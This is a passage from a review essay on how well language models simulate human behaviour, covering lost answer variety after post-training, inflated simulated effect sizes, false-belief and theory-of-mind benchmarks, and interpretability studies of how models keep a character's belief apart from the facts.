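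Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94), and on the most divisive questions post-training made the forecasts worse. They estimate that post-training lowered the average score by 1.7 points because it reduced the entropy of the models' forecasts, but raised it by 6.5 points in other ways, probably through better instruction following.

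These results don't show that base models understand disagreement better. The best base model scored only 15.9, so base models' forecasts were often not much better than an even split. A forecaster who knows nothing and always splits the probability evenly will do well only on questions where people are evenly split. Hu and colleagues also used the method that suited each kind of model, reading the base models' token probabilities but asking the post-trained models to state percentages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

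### Why missing variety inflates simulated effects

Some researchers use models in place of participants to try out experiments cheaply. Missing variety causes a particular problem here, because a common measure of effect size, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s.

Suppose people who read a message rate a policy 0.1 points higher than people who didn't, and the standard deviation within each group is 1 point. Then d is 0.1, a negligible effect. With 50 people in each group, the difference is half its standard error, which is far from statistically significant. Now suppose a model gets both averages exactly right, but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.2 within each group. Then d is 0.5, and the same difference is 2.5 times its standard error, which is statistically significant.

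Real comparisons show the same problem. In a study that Hullman and colleagues review, Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou used language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to restore the missing variety. Published experiments seldom include individual answers, so they constructed artificial participants for 63 studies. They took answers written by various language models and edited as few as possible until the groups' sizes, averages, standard deviations and effects matched the published human figures. The artificial participants in a condition all had the same prompt but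 different answers, so training penalized Chiron for putting all its probability on one answer.

In tests on 15 other studies, with about 4,300 simulated participants per model, Chiron's error in predicting the distribution of answers was 0.0755, compared with 0.1248 to 0.1638 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the unmodified Qwen model from which Chiron was made. Chiron's average error in Cohen's d was 0.224, compared with 0.798 for the unmodified Qwen model and 1.254 to 3.895 for the other three. In one comparison, the simulated participants from each of those three models gave answers with no variation.

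Ye and colleagues attribute the larger errors of GPT-6 Sol, Claude and DeepSeek to heavier post-training. That's plausible, but these models differ from Qwen in many other ways. The comparison between Qwen and Chiron is stronger evidence because it shows that further training can restore the variety.

More realistic variety didn't make Chiron better at deciding whether an effect exists. It was right on 34 of 53 significance tests, while the other models were right on 31 to 36. Chiron made far fewer false discoveries, correctly identifying 14 cases without a significant human effect, compared with 2 to 5 for the other models. But it missed more real effects, finding 20 while the others found 29 to 31.

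### Knowledge that sampling doesn't reveal

One objection is that narrow samples are weak evidence of what a model has learned about people. A model prompted to answer as a participant may give the same answer every time because it ranks that answer best, and it could still predict that people would disagree.

When Wu and colleagues sampled Claude Opus, it recovered only 10% of human variability, but its stated forecasts on text experiments were at an average distance of 0.10 from people's answers. GPT-5.2's samples had seven times as much variability, yet its stated forecasts were about as close, at 0.11. For comparison, a forecast spread evenly over all possible answers would be at 0.28, and two halves of the human participants were 0.05 apart.

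*BEHAVIORBENCH* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps using records of economic games and a large personality survey. One of the games was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away. When Huang and colleagues sampled the nine commercial models, all nine had exactly the same error, 25.8 points on a 100-point scale, almost certainly because they all kept giving the same amount.

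The table shows how far each model's answers were from people's, on average over nine game roles (on a scale of 0 to 100) and on survey questions with five possible answers. Lower is better. The last row shows how much error chance alone produces, measured by randomly resampling people's own answers. Centaur is a Llama model further trained on data from psychology experiments.

| Model | Games, sampled | Games, stated | Survey, sampled | Survey, stated |
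|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 12.2 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Resampled people | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For the general-purpose models in the table, asking for percentages cut the error by about half or more. The defender is therefore right that these models contain more information about human variety than their samples suggest. Centaur's answers vary more like people's do, but it describes that variety badly. Stating a distribution and producing one are evidently separate abilities, although models that do well at one tend to do well at the other (rank correlation 0.51).

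The models could have remembered published results. To check this, Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of 175 experiments and asked them to name the paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29, more than any other model, but its recall of titles had no significant relation to how well it matched people's average answers. That makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation, though the check did not cover the spread of answers.

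Even the stated forecasts have clear limits. On video experiments, the best forecasts were 0.25 away from people's answers, while two halves of the human participants were only 0.07 apart. Hu and colleagues also used stated percentages and report modest scores for post-trained models. Extra reasoning barely changed those scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering. More reasoning might have helped if the models had the right answer and only had trouble expressing it.

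A model can also describe how much people vary without using that information in its predictions. For example, it may correctly report, when asked, that four in ten users will decline an offer, but still give "yes" a probability of 95% when it predicts the next message. Their perplexities showed that post-trained models mostly underestimate how surprising people's messages will be. So the defender's reply supports the claim that models have learned something about how much people vary, but it doesn't show that they use this when predicting.

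### Knowing which people are hard to predict

Matching the spread of a population's answers is much easier than identifying which people are unpredictable. As with MAUVE, randomly shuffling the answers among people wouldn't change how well the distributions match, so the model that best matches a population can still predict individuals poorly. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Centaur's predictions had 93% of the standard deviation of people's answers, compared with 53–70% for leading general-purpose models. Centaur ranked second of 20 models at matching distributions but 18th at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals, although its predictions had only 53% of the standard deviation.

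Good predictions about individuals should vary less than people's real answers, because a best guess leaves out whatever is unpredictable about a person. If the predictions captured half the variance, for example, their standard deviation would be about 71% of the human one. A low percentage is a fault if the researcher wants a realistic crowd, but not by itself if the researcher wants best guesses about particular people.

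Training also improves models' predictions of distributions more than their predictions of individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on behavioural data, the models' results improved by 46–63% on distributions but only by 4–12% on individuals. Chiron likewise answered only 50.4% of questions about particular people correctly on average, though the models Ye and colleagues compared it with scored lower, at 38.2–41.8%.

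Hu and colleagues asked models to predict how people with a given characteristic would answer questions that divided groups strongly. Scores fell by 1.2 points when the prompt specified gender, but by 9.9 points when it specified how religious the respondents were. The models didn't use this extra information well enough to account for the differences between groups, even though it should make the answers easier to predict.

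The most direct evidence about individuals comes from *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026). Two small Ministral models predicted whether users of the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu would like or dislike a comment, given between 3 and 72 of the user's earlier reactions. The study used the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer as the measure of its confidence. All three kinds of uncertainty were present, since users differ, the same user may react differently to similar comments, and the models didn't see the article under discussion.

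Without further training, the larger model was right 53.6% of the time, less often than a rule that used only the share of likes among the user's earlier reactions (59.0%). The model was almost as confident when it was wrong (0.720 on average) as when it was right (0.749), so its confidence did little to show which predictions were wrong.

Schwager and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on reactions from other users. The larger model's accuracy rose to 75.8%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.200 to 0.006. A low calibration error alone would prove little, because about 61% of reactions were likes, and a forecaster who predicted a like with 61% confidence every time would also be well calibrated. But that forecaster would be equally confident when right and when wrong. The fine-tuned model was more confident when right (0.783) than when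 wrong (0.662), so it had learned something about which cases were hard.

However, the model may not have learned which people were hard to predict. These averages pool all users and comments, so it may just have recognised comments that nearly everyone likes. Before fine-tuning, its confidence fell as it saw more of a user's earlier reactions, even though its accuracy improved. After fine-tuning, its confidence rose, as it should if the model were learning about the user. But only active users have long histories, and they may be easier to predict for other reasons.

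A better test would compare forecasts for different people on the same question, so that differences in question difficulty couldn't explain the result. The model should give broader forecasts for the people it predicts less accurately. Asking those people the question again two weeks later would show whether the broad forecasts were for people who change their minds or for people with stable views that the model had failed to work out.

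Researchers could also give the model the missing information. If a forecast is broad because the model wasn't given the article, adding the article should narrow it, while adding an unrelated article of the same length should not. If the forecast is broad because the user is inconsistent, even the right article should make little difference. A model that passed these tests would be distinguishing between too little information about the person, too little information about the situation, and behavior nobody could predict.

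## What tests of belief reasoning show

A model can predict how often users turn down an offer without representing what those users believe. Psychologists designed false-belief tasks to rule out correct predictions made this way, and since 2023 these tasks have been central to a dispute over whether language models have theory of mind.

### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models two kinds of false-belief task. In one, an object moves while a character is away. In the other, a container has a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the model must predict what someone who reads the label will expect to find. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged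 in language models by itself or the tasks don't measure it.

Tomer Ullman then made small changes to stories like these, such as making the bag transparent, so that anyone can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't matter. These changes seem trivial to people, but they made GPT-3 fail. In 2024, however, Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) found that GPT-4 also beat adults on questions with six nested mental states (a three-level example is "I think that you believe that she knows").

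*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for stories a model gets wrong. The program builds stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or watching in secret. It tracks what every character believes after each action, so the right answers are always available, and it favours story openings on which the tested model is already doing badly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on one type of story, and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0% on another.

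Those are each model's lowest results across 18 types of story, and the highest were 77% and 75%. Because the search selects for failure, none of these figures measures how often models misjudge characters in ordinary stories. Sclar and colleagues also found that models struggled to keep track of where things were. Some of the difficulty therefore had little to do with reasoning about minds, since a model that loses track of an object can't work out who knows where it is.

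### Newer models on the old tests

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn report in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, do very well on the classic versions of these tests. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 got full marks on stories about an object that moves, including versions that ask what one character thinks another believes. Grok-3-mini made one mistake.

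Ullman's altered stories may now be in the training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same seven kinds of alteration, with two questions for each kind. When Claude could reason first, it scored 10 out of 10 on five of the seven kinds. Without reasoning, it scored 7 out of 10 on those five.

Nearly every model failed on the other two alterations. One put the object in a see-through container, and the other put it on top of something instead of inside. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase before Adu comes home from school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The marking scheme is based on the assumption that Adu will simply see the flower. De Haan and colleagues suspect that models fail here because the answer requires picturing the scene. The correct answer is also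 less clear than the marking implies, since Adu might well glance at the chest first.

They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. Claude's results with and without reasoning fit that view, but they cover only one model and a handful of stories.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce benchmark results that show a problem that testing only on false-belief stories would miss. The benchmark, a reworded version of the older ToMi, also includes true-belief stories, in which the character's belief is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

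| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |

The more o3-mini reasoned, the more it treated characters as mistaken, whether they were or not. Its accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy stayed at about 64%. A test with only false-belief stories would therefore have wrongly suggested that it had nearly mastered the task. More reasoning improved o1's accuracy on true-belief stories, but it still got about half of them wrong.

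### How much language alone explains

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, asked how much of people's ability to reason about beliefs could come from exposure to language. They tested 41 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 192 short passages made from 12 scenarios. Each passage stopped just before naming a location, as in "John thinks the book is in the". They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible locations.

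Only 14 of the 41 models reliably shifted their probabilities according to whether John had seen the book move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

Both people and models were also more likely to pick the book's old location after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", perhaps because saying that someone thinks something can hint that it's false. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models. Language statistics could therefore explain how people respond to "thinks", but the statistics these models learned don't fully explain how people respond to what John saw.

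*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between people and 54 open-weight models on the false-belief stories from Strachan and colleagues' study. The models got 77% right on average, and people got 98%. Neither study included closed frontier models, and all but three of the 54 models answered without reasoning first. The gap may therefore reflect the size and training of these models more than any limit on what a system can learn from text.

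### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that the two sides of the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind have been asking different questions. One side asks whether a model gives the same answers as people, and the other asks whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Both sides can be right, because a program that looks up products in a table can match people's answers in arithmetic without multiplying. Studies that report theory of mind in models mostly show matching answers, while studies that report none mostly use altered stories to argue that the computation differs.

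Some researchers want more attention paid to the computation behind belief reasoning, though psychologists disagree about what that computation is even in people. On the classical view, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and they use it to infer beliefs and desires from what someone does. But people might also imagine themselves in the other person's place, or judge directly from visible cues. A model could therefore compute as people do without having anything like a theory. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that success on false-belief stories comes from general mechanisms that also handle out-of-date photographs. They mainly examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B, with some analyses of Gemma-2-27B.

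Hu, Sosa and Ullman also warn that harder tests aren't always better, because a convoluted story may mostly test general reasoning. Companies can also train a closed model on published test items, which raises its score but may not change its underlying computation.

### Two worlds with the same logic

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to detect a theory of this kind from GPT-4o's answers alone. They reasoned that a theory should work the same way wherever it applies and give compatible results when run forwards and backwards. A theory could meet both conditions and still differ from the human one.

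In their first setting, ContainerWorld, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he may like one fruit or both. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

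A sensible person would walk to the basket only if they thought the box held nothing but a fruit they disliked. In the other 85% of cases, they would open the box. GPT-4o's predictions matched this rule better than they matched simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. They also matched it more often than always predicting the box would have, so GPT-4o correctly predicted some of the walks to the basket.

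In MovieWorld, the character is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has uncertain beliefs about which. Every case in ContainerWorld has an exact counterpart, with the later film in place of the distant basket. GPT-4o's answers again matched the sensible-person rule best, but less closely than in ContainerWorld. Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether its answers in one world predicted its answers in the other.

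| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

A single theory applied in both worlds should give correlations close to 1. GPT-4o came closest to this on beliefs, the subject of most theory-of-mind tests, and was furthest from it on desires.

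The weak correlation for actions might be partly reasonable. Walking 50 steps is much less of a burden than waiting another 85 minutes, so someone who understood people well might predict different choices. The study compared GPT-4o with rules, not with people's answers, so it doesn't show how consistent people would be across the two worlds.

That objection doesn't apply to the other check, which stays within one world. If a model predicts actions from mental states, Bayes' rule fixes what it should infer from an action:

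P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state).

Suppose Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples. A model gives a 90% chance that he walks to the basket if he likes only apples, 10% if he likes both fruits, and 5% if he likes only oranges. If the model starts with equal probabilities for these three tastes and is then told that he walked to the basket, it should give a 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 86% chance that he likes only apples.

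GPT-4o's inferences failed this test in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more forgiving check, giving each inferred belief or desire back to GPT-4o to see whether it would predict the action that the inference was supposed to explain. The results again fell short of the near-perfect score that a single theory would give. They conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than an imperfect score supports by itself. But the two clearly don't fit together as they would if both came from one consistent model of Jason.

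The researchers tested only GPT-4o, an old model. They used its May 2024 version, ran the tests in November 2024, and published the results in the 2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society. They expect other models to do similarly, but their result provides little direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What newer models can do with beliefs

Results for GPT-5 suggest that it still has part of the problem seen in GPT-4o. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), a model had to move people and objects between rooms until the characters held specified beliefs, rather than answer questions about a story as in the usual false-belief task. For example, to make Liam falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model could let him see it there, send him out of the room and then move the clock.

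GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It was about as good at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them. But its success varied more than people's did across the five settings in which the same goals appeared, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding. This resembles GPT-4o's trouble moving from containers to films, though Slater and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5's predictions and inferences agree.

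In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can adapt their own choices to what a partner knows. Researchers sometimes call this ability functional theory of mind, to distinguish it from the literal theory of mind needed to predict a character's behavior. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. For example, if one is a chef and the other is a pilot, the words might be "oven", "cockpit", "tray" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "tray", because it suits both professions. If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should pick "cockpit", because the pilot has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, both should pick the neutral "house".

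Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, got nearly every game right when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, the right move depended on recognising their mutual ignorance, and Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Even with that prompt, most of the 14 models coordinated in only 10–30% of these games, usually because a player chose the word that fitted its own profession. The test used only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have helped it.

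### Scoring uncertainty about a character

Nearly all of these tests have one correct answer. If the correct answer is that Anna will look in the drawer, a model that gives that answer gets full marks whether it is 55% or 99.9% sure. The tests therefore reward a confident reading of a character, even when a careful reader would be unsure.

In one story that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy cleaning the kitchen has just spilled flour everywhere when his father comes in and remarks how clean everything is. The expected answer is that the father is being sarcastic. Claude and Grok-3-mini both considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the flour yet, and lost marks. The scoring could not credit a model for giving a 60% chance to sarcasm and a 40% chance to the father not having noticed.

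*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) similarly criticizes recent AI work on inferring mental states, because most of it scores answers to questions and doesn't capture people's graded uncertainty. Graded judgments can be studied, since older computational models of how people infer mental states reproduce them.

Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were on some tasks, but not on the false-belief stories. They also left confidence ratings out of their version of a test about what characters think of one another's thoughts. On a set of two-choice questions, the models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones with a score of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for people (0.5 would mean no separation).

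An item that scored uncertainty could start from the story about Anna's keys. In the clear version, she is out of the house when Ben takes them from the drawer. In the unclear version, she walks past the open door as he takes them, and the story doesn't say whether she looks in. Suppose 98 of 100 readers of the clear version say she will look for them in the drawer, but only 70 of 100 readers of the unclear version say so. The table shows how three imaginary models would score if each reader's answer counted as an outcome to predict. Lower surprisal is better.

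| Model | Probability of "drawer", clear / unclear | Average surprisal, clear story (bits) | Average surprisal, unclear story (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sure | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.15 | 2.00 |
| Always hedges | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Adjusts to the story | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

All three models give the drawer the higher probability in both stories, so an ordinary test would give them the same perfect score. Under this scoring, the model that is always sure does worse on the unclear story than a 50/50 prediction, which would score 1 bit, and the model that always hedges does poorly on the clear one. Only a model that lowers its confidence in response to what makes Anna hard to predict does well on both.

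The test would also need a control, because a model might become less certain whenever a story contains an extra detail. In the control, Anna could walk past the door before Ben arrives, which adds a sentence but gives no reason for doubt. Readers' answers are a convenient but imperfect target, since some of the spread comes from careless reading. A stricter version would film real people coming back for their keys and score the model's predictions against where they looked.

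Trott and colleagues came close to testing whether models can predict how divided people will be. They compared the models' log odds for the two locations with the split in people's answers on each passage. The best model explained 26% of the variation. But this measure doesn't reflect a model's overall confidence, since doubling all its log odds would make it much more confident and leave the 26% unchanged. The passages also varied in what the character knew and how the question was worded, but not in how clear it was whether the character had seen the move.

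Muchovej and colleagues' check with Bayes' rule does take account of how confident a model is. In the example with Jason, a model that was 99% sure he liked only apples would be more confident than its other answers justified, even if he did like only apples. However, the check tests only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model that was far too sure of every action it predicted could pass if it were equally sure of every inference.

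*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing uncertainty explicitly. Its 2,415 items test whether models can judge if new evidence is strong enough to change a character's mind. In one example, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. The expected answer is that she should change her mind if she tastes almond in the foam, but not if she only sees a carton of almond milk nearby. Models accepted good evidence much more reliably than they rejected weak evidence. Even MiniMax-M2.5, the most accurate model at deciding whether a belief should change, had a gap of 46 percentage points between the two.

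Questions about what the character now believed included "uncertain" as an option. After weak but relevant evidence, the models chose the new belief in 49% of answers and "uncertain" in 26%, so at most a quarter of answers were the expected one, that the character kept the old belief. Chan and colleagues scored "uncertain" as wrong in these cases, although they accept that weak evidence might leave someone less confident. The option also describes Noor's state of mind, not the model's confidence in its reading of her, so a model could choose it with complete confidence that Noor is unsure about the milk.

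## How a model keeps another's belief apart from the facts

To predict where Anna will look for her keys, a model has to track both the drawer, where she thinks they are, and the coat pocket, where Ben put them. Several research groups have used short stories much like Anna's to trace how open models do this. Their accounts fit together fairly well, but much of the machinery they describe also handles things that have no mind.

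### Decoding the belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in another. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether Noor would believe it. The two answers differ whenever Noor misses the swap.

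The probes read the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The outputs of many heads showed whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative attention heads. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this" had almost no effect. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this, and it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66% but lowered its accuracy on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. Mistral got both versions right in 58% of scenarios, up from 31%, so it had become better at telling them apart. Pushing the heads in random directions had no similar effect.

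Steering helped a second model, DeepSeek-7B, less. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The steering mostly made it treat more characters as mistaken, much as longer reasoning did with o3-mini. These activations influence both models' answers about belief, but only Mistral's results suggest that steering improved its tracking of who knew what.

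In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe follow-up work by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues on more models. The decoded representations of a character's belief changed with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, while representations of the facts were fairly stable.

### Looking the belief up

Probing and steering don't reveal how the model worked out what Noor believes. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the steps Llama-3-70B takes to work out a character's belief, using stories set in a restaurant. Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

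As it processes the story, the model labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the jar and the beer each get a label meaning "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one meaning "second". The model then copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which ties the three together. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the same two labels also reach the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the labels at "coffee" and retrieve the label "second drink". Another match uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these matches a lookback.

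The clearest evidence that the model uses a label to find the word comes from a patching experiment. The researchers wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at its last token into the original story, where the right answer was "coffee". When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", which means that the token already held the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Those activations evidently encoded a label, something like "the first drink", which the model then used to find "beer", the first drink in the original story.

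The model uses one more lookback to handle what characters can see. If Bob can't observe Carla, the right answer about his view of her cup is "unknown". If he can, it is "coffee". The model gives the sentence about visibility its own label and later uses that label to connect Bob with what Carla did. Between layers 24 and 31, patching both that sentence and the question changed the answer, but patching either one alone did not, as one would expect if two copies of a label have to match. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves, though their results are consistent with it being the observed character's label.

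In the example of Anna's keys, this account suggests that the model would label the drawer with Anna and the keys, and the coat pocket with Ben and the keys. A question about Anna would then lead the model to the drawer. Because Anna was away when Ben moved the keys, no label connects her to the coat pocket.

Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, so their account explains only its successes. The restaurant stories are also simpler than Anna's in one respect, since a character who can't see is ignorant rather than mistaken. But they report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, which includes Noor's story and has characters who hold false beliefs.

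### A slot and a router

In a lookback, the believer's name is part of an address. This doesn't explain how a model separates a question about Anna's view from a question about the facts when the text contains both. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using simple texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

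The method keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a few directions in the activations that control the answer, meaning that copying only the part of the activations along those directions from another run changes the answer as intended. Such a search can find directions that work even though the model doesn't normally use them, so the tests that follow matter more than the search.

Steele and colleagues found a slice, at the token where the text names the colour, that controlled the model's answers about what Anna believed. The same slice controlled answers about reality almost as strongly, at 87–95% of its full effect across models from three families. They call it the value slot. It holds "blue" or "red" but doesn't mark the colour as a belief or a fact.

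The separation happens at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. To test this, they copied in a slice from a text about a different object in a different colour, such as one saying that Anna believes a bowl is green. A question that would have got the answer "red" then got "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, every time. If the slice had held a colour, the model should have answered "green". A slice from a text about reality had the opposite effect.

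The belief router and the reality router are different slices. When the researchers used one in place of the other, it produced at most 28% of the normal effect. They also removed the routers from ordinary runs without replacing them. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to zero on the belief question and from 100% to 2% on the reality question, while removing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference. The swaps show that a router can change the answer, and the removals show that the model depends on the routers in ordinary runs.

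At the colour word, a linear probe could perfectly classify whether the colour came from the clause about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the slot that controlled the answer did not encode this difference, so a probe would have pointed to the wrong place.

Texts don't always state what someone believes. In the example of Anna's keys, the model has to infer her belief from what she saw. Steele and colleagues compared stated and inferred beliefs and found that both end up in the same slot. In their base models, a slice trained on either kind controlled the other at 74–97% of full strength. However, the two kinds of belief reached the slot differently. Changing which painter a character had watched reversed an inferred belief about 99% of the time, but adding a sentence about what the character saw left a stated belief unchanged in at least 95% of cases. Steele and colleagues suggest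 that when the belief has to be inferred, a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues found fills the slot.

The ability to infer beliefs from what a character saw appeared between 3 and 7 billion weights. Three models of about 3 billion weights failed to do it reliably, while three 7-billion-weight models succeeded regardless of the order of events. The smaller models failed partly because they had trouble understanding the task. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy depended heavily on which painter acted last. With four worked examples, its accuracy stayed the same but no longer depended on the order. Examples didn't help it when a belief and a fact conflicted, because it then learned to answer based on the order of events. The comparison across sizes mixes model families, and only Qwen shows the change within one family.

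### A signal that a belief is out of date

Steele and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed whose perspective the question was about. Sahin and colleagues instead always asked about the character and changed whether her belief was out of date. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue, then either drives away before Bob, the owner, moves it to Juniper Lane or watches him move it. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck.

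The researchers tested each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B by copying its output from one version of a story into another and measuring how far this shifted the model's preference between the two streets. Some pairs of stories differed only in whether Alice's belief was out of date. The researchers swapped the streets in these pairs to keep the right answer the same. Other pairs differed only in the right answer, and others differed in both.

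The heads that mattered when Alice's belief went out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, while those that mattered when the answer changed were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects. The correlation across all heads was 0.98, compared with 0.81 or less for either effect alone. The sum gave a similar correlation in Gemma-2-27B (0.986). So the model seems to combine two largely separate operations, one that signals that a belief no longer matches the facts and one that fetches the answer. If combining them had needed a third group of heads, the sum would not have predicted those heads' effects.

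Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signal affects what the model retrieves by adding it to the activations in stories where Alice knew about the move. The later heads, which had attended mainly to the truck's current location, now attended more to the old one. Subtracting the signal in false-belief stories had the reverse effect. The model's answers changed much less. It named the old location 31% of the time when the signal was added, and the new location 5% of the time when it was subtracted. The signal therefore influences which location the later heads attend to, but other parts of the model must also affect its answer.

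### Old photographs and copied lists

A photograph, like a belief, can be out of date. Sahin and colleagues wrote versions of their stories in which a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck appears in the picture. They also wrote short Python programs. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` just gives the same list a second name. After `a` changes, the copy is out of date in the same way as Alice's belief.

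Mostly the same heads were involved in all three tasks. Surprisingly, the effects of divergence in belief stories correlated more strongly across heads with those in code (0.90) than with those in photograph stories (0.76). The correlation between photograph stories and code was 0.85.

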